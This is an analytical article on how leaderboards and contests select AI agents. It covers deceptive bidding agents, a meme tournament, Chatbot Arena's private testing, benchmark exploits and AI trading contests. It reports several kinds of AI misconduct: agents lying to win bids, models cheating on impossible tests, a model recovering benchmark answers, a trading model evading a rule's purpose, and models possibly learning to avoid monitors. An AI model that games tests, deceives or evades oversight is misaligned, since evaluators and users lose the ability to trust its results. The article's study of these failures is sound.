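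The agents became more deceptive, but they had already made false claims in most sessions. The larger change was in how often they won. Greater deception may not explain all of that change, because an agent that reviews a lost bid can also learn what the client wants. When the researchers asked agents to find honest strategies, some won even more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid.

Those "honest" agents still made false claims. Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, made more than five per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this guidance, although the honest agents' false claims occurred in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign of the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims, which weakens the comparison between honest and deceptive strategies. They also report that deceptive strategies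 transferred better to new scenarios, based on nine scenarios per strategy.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means one that rarer alternatives can't displace once it is common. Testing that would require a population in which strategies spread or die out over many generations. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this experiment had no selection at the level of the population. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, and the researchers neither removed losing agents nor copied winning ones. The agents knew they were trying to win and saw how they had done, so the experiment is evidence about how agents respond to incentives.

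### A tournament that harmful strategies lost

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which breaking the rules was a losing strategy. Ten agents, each using a different language model, chose internet memes to post in simulated online communities and earned points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or mocked a disability. The agents were warned that such memes could be removed if posted.

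The table shows the top three and bottom two agents. The last column is each agent's average gain per round divided by the standard deviation of its gains, so a low figure means small or erratic gains.

| Agent's model | Final karma | Harmful choices | Average gain / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% | 2.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% | 2.44 |
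| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% | 0.27 |

The rules of the game largely explain this result. In the right community, a harmless meme earned six times its base value. A harmful one also earned six times its base value if it stayed up, but it had a 30% chance of being removed, in which case it lost four times its base value. Its expected gain was therefore three times its base value, and base values for harmful memes were only slightly higher on average. Sakib and colleagues calculate that the best harmful option was worth less than the best harmless one in all 98 events they used.

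How long the contest lasts also matters. With the average base values, a harmful meme earns 5,100 karma if it stays up and loses 3,400 if it is removed, while a harmless one earns about 4,540. After one round, an agent that posts a harmful meme has a 70% chance of being ahead of one that posts a harmless meme. If both keep making the same choice for ten rounds, the first agent is ahead only if none of its memes were removed, and the chance of that is 3%. Someone who picked the leader after one round would therefore tend to pick a rule-breaker, even though rule-breaking earns less karma in the long run.

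Removals did not seem to discourage the agents. They chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Part of this gap arises because the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. Based on each agent's overall rates in the tournament, that would explain a gap of only about 5 percentage points.

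In separate tests with three models, Sakib and colleagues told agents that they would have to leave the simulation if they missed a karma target. This threat raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Neither a higher target alone nor threatening language alone raised it.

Actually replacing the lowest earners might have had the opposite effect, because the two Gemma agents, which made the most harmful choices, would have been replaced first. The tournament involved no copying or replacement, so it can't show whether selection would have outweighed the agents' response to the threat.

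## What public leaderboards have selected

The agents in those experiments existed only for research, but public rankings can influence which models companies release and which ones customers try. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, which launched in 2023 and ranks chatbots by visitors' votes.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, explains how it turns these votes into scores. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from contests between pairs. It gives each chatbot i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

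P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points:

score = 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ

On this scale, a model should win 57% of votes against a rival 50 points below it, and 64% against one 100 points below. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

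Luck also affects the scores. After n votes between evenly matched models, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The ranking allows for this by making a model's rank one plus the number of models whose ranges of plausible scores lie entirely above its own.

This rule can favor models with few votes. Suppose the leader has 1,300 points, give or take 5. A new model with 1,280 points, give or take 20, shares first place because its range overlaps the leader's, while an established model with the same score, give or take 5, ranks lower.

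### Meta's 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena lets companies test unreleased models under invented names. A company could therefore apply best-of-n selection to whole models by testing several versions, comparing their scores and publishing only the one it preferred.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It traced 27 unreleased versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. It found none from academic laboratories. The later version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS conference, adds that Meta then released a model that ranked second.

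Meta offered a different model for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized its entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena said it would add the downloadable version as a separate entry.

Meta's gain from testing 27 versions is unknown, because the researchers could not see the private scores. To estimate the possible gain, they simulated a company that keeps the highest-scoring of several versions. With 20 versions, the winner scored about 50 points more than a single version would on average. In an earlier form of the simulation, the gain was about 100 points.

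The result depends mostly on how much the versions truly differ, which the researchers had to assume. The table separates luck from lasting differences for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

| | All versions equally good | True scores vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average lead over a typical version | 14 points | 47 points |
| Part of the lead due to luck | 14 | 4 |
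| Part that would remain with new votes | 0 | 43 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives slightly larger leads, 18 and 56 points, because it uses a formula that overstates the average maximum. In both calculations, the lead is large only when the versions really differ in how much voters like them.

The researchers also entered their own models, from the AI company Cohere. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Anyone can check this arithmetic, though the researchers were not neutral, because Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard.

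### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' ranges of plausible scores overlap. Each score was uncertain by about 21 points either way, so luck alone would put two identical models about 12 points apart on average, and the 17-point gap is unremarkable. But the researchers' argument was that a company can raise its score without improving its model by always publishing the higher of two such scores, which here would add about 6 points on average.

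LMArena also argues that the effect of luck is small and temporary. In its simulation, based on real votes, a company that tested 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points, close to the 14 points in the table. This overstatement shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model. If the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones halves it, and if only new votes count, it disappears. This argument holds, so luck is a poor explanation for a large lead that has lasted through many thousands of votes.

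The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing a version with a higher true score is not a problem, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is reasonable if a user cares about voters' preferences, but testing more versions is still an advantage. A company with 27 versions has more chances to find one that suits voters unusually well than a rival that enters one version, equally good on average.

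LMArena says its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as the site had room for. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge that the site favored the largest companies, although some of the nine were the researchers' own test entries. LMArena also promised to state that every company may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. Even with equal permission, companies won't all test the same number of versions, since a small laboratory may have only one.

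### Luck, taste and quality

New votes can correct for luck, but they can't distinguish a better model from one that merely suits voters' taste. Wang and colleagues describe how models trained on people's preferences learn to write at length, agree with the user and adopt an authoritative tone, because raters have tended to approve of these traits. A model with these traits will keep its score if new voters share the earlier voters' taste. Its advantage then persists under new votes as an exploit's would, although pleasing voters breaks no rule.

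One experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested whether a company can train for this audience. The researchers trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They used an AI judge to compare each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from Arena visitors. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

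| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. LMArena correctly objects that the experiment can't show a 112% gain on the real site, because it used a fixed set of questions and no human votes. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can improve answers to Arena-style questions without improving general knowledge. But MMLU doesn't measure how helpful a conversation is, so some of the gain could be a real improvement in chatting.

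Companies that test more versions also see more of the visitors' questions. When the researchers increased their test versions from one to three, the share of Arena questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Some new votes are on repeated questions, since 7.3% of the questions visitors asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The operators defend this kind of fitting, arguing in a quote published by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether they are right depends on the user, because a model that pleases most visitors may be a good choice for casual conversation but a poor one for checking a contract.

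### What changed afterwards

The site, now called Arena, adopted several of the critics' points in its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Under the policy, all companies may test multiple versions before release. If a company tested a model anonymously, the model's score stays preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Once testing of a public model begins, the company can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Retired models now appear on a public list.

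The policy also covers cases like Llama 4. A company that wants a score at launch for a model that isn't yet generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

Companies can still withdraw unreleased versions, and Arena reports those versions' results only to the company. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a model was the only one its maker tested or the best of 27. Arena also shares visitors' conversations with companies to help them improve the unreleased models it tests, so they can still train for the voters' taste.

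### Exploits on agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks usually use automatic tests instead of voters, so scores depend less on taste and more on loopholes. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. The tasks are public and the agents can use the internet, so an agent can sometimes find a solution online instead of working it out.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that an agent from the company OpenBlock contained encrypted solutions. The benchmark's maintainers removed it, and the company apologized publicly. QuantFlow's agent included each task's test files, which the company called an accident. The maintainers removed that entry too, but invited QuantFlow to resubmit. In several attempts, an agent called ForgeCode downloaded a solution and added it to its own instructions, so the maintainers changed those scores to zero.

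The leaderboard's maintainers distinguish cheating, where people rig an entry, from reward hacking, where a model finds a loophole itself. Their new rules require entrants to submit a full record of every successful attempt, which an AI judge checks for exploits. Attempts that used an exploit score zero, and the maintainers remove rigged entries. These rules should make the ranking more reliable, but entrants don't have to submit records of failed attempts, so the maintainers can't learn how often agents tried an exploit that didn't work.

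Exploits can also make up much of a good score on other benchmarks. Rogero reports that in June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts. If that is right, the score measured the model's ability to find answers as well as its ability to write code.

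Rogero also describes Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. In 18 runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and tried to recover the answers, and it succeeded twice.

### Flawed tests without cheating

Some benchmark scores are wrong even though nobody cheated. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports severe problems in eight of ten popular agent benchmarks. For example, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey when the right answer was 63 minutes. According to the website moogician, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, after finding faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

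That website also describes an AI agent that searched 13 benchmarks for ways to inflate scores, and it rated all 13 at critical risk. This is evidence that loopholes are common, but not that highly ranked agents used them.

Repairing flawed tests may leave most of a ranking unchanged. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and corrected them in version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. A correlation that high is possible even if the agents in first and fifth place swap positions, so it is less reassuring about the top place than about the ranking as a whole.

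### How often models use exploits

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass, which let them measure exploits without judging each case. In one version, they changed the expected answer in a single test to contradict the written instructions. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told models to follow the instructions, so any program that passed must have violated them.

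The table combines their results with METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 on two task sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, and with Cursor's figure for SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Task | Exploits found |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST: varied software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| o3 | RE-Bench: AI research tasks | About 30% of runs |
| GPT-5 | Impossible software repairs, one wrong test | 76% of tasks |
| GPT-5 | Impossible software repairs, contradictory tests | 54% of tasks |
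| Claude Opus 4.1 | Impossible software repairs, contradictory tests | 50% of tasks |
| o3 | Impossible software repairs, contradictory tests | 49% of tasks |
| GPT-5 | Impossible short programming problems, one wrong test | 2.9% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful attempts |

How often a model uses exploits depends at least as much on the task as on the model. METR suggests that o3 used exploits more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder. The rates for impossible tasks are not estimates of ordinary behavior, since honest work could not pass.

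Breaking instructions to pass tests can still affect scores on a real benchmark if some of its tests are faulty. Suppose one task in ten has a test that contradicts its instructions. A model that passes such tests 76% of the time would score 7.6 points more than an equally capable model that always follows the instructions. Leading models can be much closer than that. On one benchmark reported by R&D World, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. In the system card, the safety report published with GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

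Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, its cheating rate on short problems with contradictory tests fell to 1%, from 92% under a looser prompt. The same instruction lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the software repairs, letting the model hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

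Simply telling a model not to cheat may do little to prevent cheating. METR ran o3 on a research task 20 times under each of several prompts, and the model planned an exploit in 80% of runs both with and without the words "Please do not cheat".

Repeated attempts increase exploits as well as honest passes. Across the models Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary repair tasks from 80% to 83% and the exploit rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

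The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models use exploits more often. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally did, but that newer Claude models used fewer exploits than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models used fewer exploits overall.

### A score that depends on the treatment of exploits

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before the model's release. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent program, though it doesn't give a percentage. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

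| Treatment of detected exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A leaderboard whose operators never checked for exploits would in effect publish the highest figure. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, but METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

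### Selection or training

A count of exploits leaves out any that went undetected. METR once checked the same runs of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two ways, using an AI monitor and a check of unusually high scores. The monitor found four exploits, and the score check found three, including two that the monitor also found. If the methods miss exploits independently, there were about six in total, one of which neither method found. But both methods could easily miss a subtle exploit, in which case the true number would be higher.

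Exploits are also harder to detect in realistic tasks. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of exploits on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. If monitors with those lower rates found exploits in 10% of a benchmark's attempts, with no false alarms, the true share would be 15% to 24%. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

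Companies also rarely publish the versions they reject, which makes it hard to separate the effects of selection from those of training. GPT-5.6 Sol may use exploits because its training rewarded them, because OpenAI chose a version that scored well partly by using them, or both. Comparing the exploit rates of the released and rejected versions would help, but METR's report covers only the model OpenAI was about to release.

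There is direct evidence that training can have this effect even when no one chooses between versions. Rogero describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3, as training progressed, increasingly favored what an automatic grader rewarded when that conflicted with a person's instructions.

No similar evidence exists for selection on leaderboards, but Arena may already have some of the necessary data. It has privately given companies scores for versions they never released. Publishing those scores without names would show how far the chosen versions led the rest, and how much of that lead remained after new votes.

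## AI trading agents ranked by profit

An agent trading on a live exchange can't look up the answers, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. Its profit is therefore harder to fake than most benchmark scores, but it also depends much more on luck.

### Six models with $10,000 each

On October 18, 2025, the company Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a trading contest separate from the Arena that ranks chatbots. Six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money until November 3. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six had the same instructions and received the same prices and indicators every two to three minutes, but no news.

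The models could bet on a price rising or falling and could use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money put up. With leverage of 17, a $1,000 stake controls a $17,000 position. A 1% price move gains or loses 17% of the stake, and a move of about 6% in the wrong direction loses all of it.

While the contest was running, Nof1 warned that "early successes may be the result of luck", and the lead did change repeatedly. TheBitTimes' *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025) reported early on that DeepSeek and Grok were ahead with gains of over 14%. On October 23, Qwen led with $13,242 to DeepSeek's $12,246, according to ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by October 27. DeepSeek was ahead on October 31, but Qwen overtook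 it before the contest ended.

The table takes leverage and balances from Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. It gives two versions of the final result, one derived from the profits and losses that Protos published and one from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which attributes its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Leverage, October 31 | Balance, October 31 | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
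|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 16.7 | $13,121 | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.9 | $14,764 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | $8,835 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | 12.7 | $6,119 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.3 | $3,307 | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | $2,473 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The outlets agree on the two winners but differ on how much the other four agents lost. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports, citing the organizers, that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which fits Protos' figure but not ForkLog's. ForkLog notes that the results it lists are better than those the contest's website showed.

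Anyone who copied the leader partway through would have done badly. Someone who began copying DeepSeek on October 31, when it was in first place, would have lost about 29% by November 3. Someone who began on October 27 would have lost at least 39% copying Qwen or at least 47% copying DeepSeek.

### Leverage at both ends of the ranking

The two models with the most leverage on October 31 finished first and last, as we would expect if high-variance candidates tend to finish near the top or bottom of a ranking. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from a single contest among six models, and the same result would occur one time in 15 if leverage had no effect on rank.

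The leverage figures are also uncertain. Datawallet lists positive Sharpe ratios for Gemini and GPT-5 when they had lost 67% and 75% of their money, which makes its other numbers less trustworthy. Leverage on each position is also a poor measure of total risk because it leaves out how much of the account is in use. Datawallet describes Qwen as keeping over 80% of its capital idle between trades, while GPT-5 held positions in every available coin at once.

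In one of Nof1's examples, from October 20, Claude held a bitcoin position worth $68,732 in an account worth $12,296. The account was up 23%, and about three quarters of that gain came from the bitcoin position. Claude also held positions in two other coins, and a 1% fall in all three would have cost the account 7.4%. Claude ended the contest with a loss of at least 31%.

Nof1's choices encouraged bets of this size. In early trials, the models made many small trades and lost their profits to fees, so Nof1 asked for fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage and told the models to bet more when they were more confident. Qwen consistently reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. Yet Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading results.

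Across Nof1's trial runs, such habits stayed fairly constant, while the models' rankings changed from run to run. If that is true more generally, someone who picks the winner of one contest learns more about how it trades than about how well it will do next time.

A comparison with random trading suggests that the leaders needed no skill. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model had done near the contest's peak. But that model was the best of six, and if six random traders had independent results, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time. The true chance is lower, because traders in the same few coins tend to win and lose together. Ross found no model whose results stood out from random trading at the end of the contest.

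### Six profits in 32 attempts

Nof1 then ran a larger tournament with US technology stocks, split into four contests. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that $320,000 was at stake, with $10,000 for each of eight models in each contest. In one contest the models had to trade defensively, in another they could see their rivals' results, and in a third they used high leverage.

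After two weeks, only six of the 32 accounts had made a profit, and about a third of all the money was gone, according to a 2026 Bloomberg article published by ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest where models could see their rivals' performance. It placed 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen placed 1,418 with the same prompt.

A contest can produce a profitable winner even when most entrants lose money. If each model has a six-in-32 chance of a profit and their results are independent, at least one of eight will make a profit about 81% of the time. The same article cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

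The best agents may also be absent from public contests. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted in the article, knows of no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects people who build one to keep quiet about it. This would reverse the usual survivorship bias, because the successes would be missing from the record.

### Market exposure and alpha

Between October 31 and the end of the first contest, Gemini's and GPT-5's balances rose while the other four fell. Both had bet on falling prices more often than most of the other models, and the market had turned down. The ranking can therefore change because the market changes direction, even if no model's skill has changed.

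Analysts separate the two by estimating an agent's market exposure, or beta, which is how much its return tends to change when the market moves by one percentage point. The rest of the return is alpha. If cash earns nothing, then

return = beta × market return + alpha

Suppose the market rises 20% in one year and falls 20% in the next, and two agents keep the same beta and alpha throughout.

| | Beta | Alpha | Return when the market rises 20% | Return when it falls 20% |
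|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 1.5 | −3% | +27% | −33% |
| Careful agent | 0.5 | +4% | +14% | −6% |

The bold agent finishes the first year 13 points ahead of the careful agent, although its own choices lose 3% and the careful agent's earn 4%. An investor could get the 30% return that the bold agent got from the market by borrowing to buy an index fund, and would avoid the 3% loss.

Fuller versions of the formula also subtract the return from investment styles, such as a preference for growth stocks or for recent winners.

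### Ninety-one runs and no sign of stock-picking skill

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) reports tests of six models on three periods of the US stock market: the rise of 2026, the decline of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The agents started with $100,000, could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies, and made decisions after every fifth trading day. In some of the 91 runs, the companies' names and the dates were hidden.

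No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the typical run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also replaced each stock an agent bought or sold with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and the agents' decisions did about as well as the random ones.

When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the random seed, their results were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. If results follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between runs means a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With that much variation and as many runs per model as in Wang's study, six equally good models would be expected to finish about 9 points apart from first to last. Luck alone could therefore explain the whole difference between the best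 and worst models, though it might explain less, because the 5.2 points cover all three periods and results may have varied less in 2026.

Even a real alpha is hard to detect. The typical uncertainty in one run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so a single run of that length could clearly show only an alpha of about 14% a year or more. An investor would need about eight years of results to detect an alpha of 5% a year. The average over all the runs is better evidence, and it suggests that these agents have little skill, if any. But Wang tested small and mid-size models with public news and a plain prompt, so an agent with better data or tools could do better.

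The table shows how the models' ranking depended on the market. It uses the runs in which names and dates were hidden, and three of the six models had only one such run per period.

| Model | 2026 return | 2026 beta | 2022 return | 2022 beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | 0.59 | +0.4% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | 0.35 | −3.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | 0.59 | −5.3% | 0.58 |
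| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | 0.70 | −8.4% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | 0.23 | +1.4% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | 0.19 | −1.6% | 0.25 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | 1 | −18.6% | 1 |

The two models with the least exposure came last in the rising market of 2026 but first and third in the falling market of 2022. This limits the claim that ranking by results favors risk-takers. When agents take the same kind of risk, such as holding more stocks, they succeed or fail together. After a rise, the ranking favors agents that took more of that risk, and after a fall it favors those that took less. The earlier calculations assumed that each candidate's luck was independent, which gives risky candidates many separate chances to reach the top.

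An agent's instructions also strongly affect how much risk it takes. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given one added rule, to hold 30% in cash if the market looked uncertain or weak, the share of its account in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. In a related test, three models were allowed to borrow to invest up to twice their capital, but none borrowed. In Alpha Arena, where the instructions encouraged large positions, every model used leverage. A ranking of trading models therefore partly reflects how well their instructions suited the market.

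### When a flawed test produces the profit

Researchers can repeat a test on past prices, unlike a live contest, but this kind of testing introduces loopholes. Wang gives the example of a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. Many tests match news to prices by date, so a trade at the 4 p.m. close can use a headline published that evening. On the 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade with this flaw and lost 0.07% without it.

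A developer who tried many trading rules on the flawed test would tend to unknowingly keep those that benefited from tomorrow's news. Such a rule would keep its advantage on every rerun, as an exploit does, but lose it once someone traded with real money. In Wang's experiments, however, giving the agents the evening's headlines early did not raise their returns. Their orders went through only at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news.

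A second possible loophole is for an agent to trade on its memory of how stocks performed. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna recalled fairly well which stocks had risen and fallen in 2022. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for the period after its training data ended. Showing the model the real company names did not improve its forecasts, so it seems not to have used this knowledge, but another agent might.

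In one Nof1 trial, where a model could make only three "hold" decisions in a row, Gemini 2.5 Flash deliberately evaded the rule. It complained about the limit in its reasoning, made a meaningless update to its trading plan to reset the count, and went back to holding. This followed the rule's wording but not its purpose. Nof1 doesn't report that the evasion raised profits, so the example doesn't show that rule-breakers win trading contests.

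### Ranking by return and by stock selection

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, compared ten models on large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid company names and dates to keep the models from relying on memory. Five models beat the market. But once the researchers removed the effects of the market and of investment styles, only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from its stock selection, by just 0.2%.

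The table covers the five models that beat the market. The middle column shows each model's average return, which Zhu and colleagues divided into market, style and selection. These averages differ from the leaderboard figures, which are medians of several runs.

| Model | Leaderboard return | Average return used in the analysis | Part due to stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +70.3% | −0.7% |
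| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +36.9% | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +53.3% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +51.8% | +0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +48.6% | −7.4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the rankings by return and by selection diverge sharply, since GPT-5.5 ranks second by return but sixth by selection, and Claude ranks fourth by return but first by selection. Across all ten models, though, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.83, and the bottom four models are in the same order in both.

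Much of the remaining difference seems to come from comparing a median with an average. GPT-5.5's average return is far below its median, probably because at least one of its runs went badly. Ranking the agents by average return puts GPT-5.5 fifth and Claude third, and raises the correlation with the selection ranking to 0.95.

Market and style exposure explain why most of the agents in this benchmark made money, but the differences in their profits came mainly from stock selection. The contribution of stock selection varied by 78 percentage points between models, compared with 17 for style and 13 for the market. Ranking by profit identified the worst stock-pickers quite well, but it worked less well for ordering the models near the top, where a user would choose.

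The four lowest-ranked models replaced their holdings far more often than any of the other six. Frequent trading usually costs money whatever the market does, so a profit ranking can correctly penalize it.

### Two fleets of user-run agents

Contests among six or ten models involve little selection. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers larger groups, on two platforms where users set up their own agents. The researchers belong to DX Research Group, which built and runs both platforms, so they have data that outsiders lack but also an interest in how the results look. Still, they report that neither group of agents had any advantage over the market.

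On the first platform, users put real money into 3,505 accounts that traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16.2% made a profit, and the typical account lost about half its money. All the accounts used the same language model, so ranking them would have reflected settings, timing and luck, not differences between models. On March 1, within one hour, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin, so a user who spread money across several top accounts could still have made nearly the same bet in each.

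The second platform ran from June 2026, mostly with simulated money and live prices. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 completed trades into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest, yet the median leverage was 5.0 in every group. At that leverage, a typical one-day price move would raise or lower the value of the stake by about 8% in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile.

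An exchange liquidates a leveraged position, closing it by force, when losses have used up most of the stake. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency made about 11% of the trades but had 62% of the 205 liquidations. By these figures, roughly 18% of their trades ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of all others. The simulation closed failing positions later than the real exchange would, so real losses could have come sooner.

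Lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage, and each step up on the user's risk setting added 0.425 to leverage. Success was much less persistent. The correlation between an agent's rank in one period and its rank in the next was 0.018 in one test and 0.07 in another, and neither was significant. The reported significance levels suggest that the first test had only about 25 observations and the second about 500, so the second is better evidence against strong persistence in rank.

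A strict profit ranking favors high-variance candidates when differences in risk are lasting and differences in success are mostly temporary. However, Barton and colleagues don't say whether the top-ranked agents took more risk than the rest. The riskiest settings also led to many liquidations, so agents with those settings might rank last over a long enough period.

### Why agents bought what they saw

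Agents on the second platform often bought assets that had just moved sharply. Each agent saw a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. These assets accounted for 46.5% of purchases and other new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

Barton and colleagues found that agents behave this way because of what the list displays. They compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which was not. The two had done about equally well, yet agents chose the third 1.75 times as often. This difference shows the effect of being displayed, so it isn't evidence that agents prefer winners.

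Agents also opened positions after a rapid price rise 2.46 times as often as expected given how common such rises were. They may have preferred assets that were already rising, or this may be another effect of the list. Either way, it wasn't profitable, because prices on average did not continue in the agents' favor over the next four hours.

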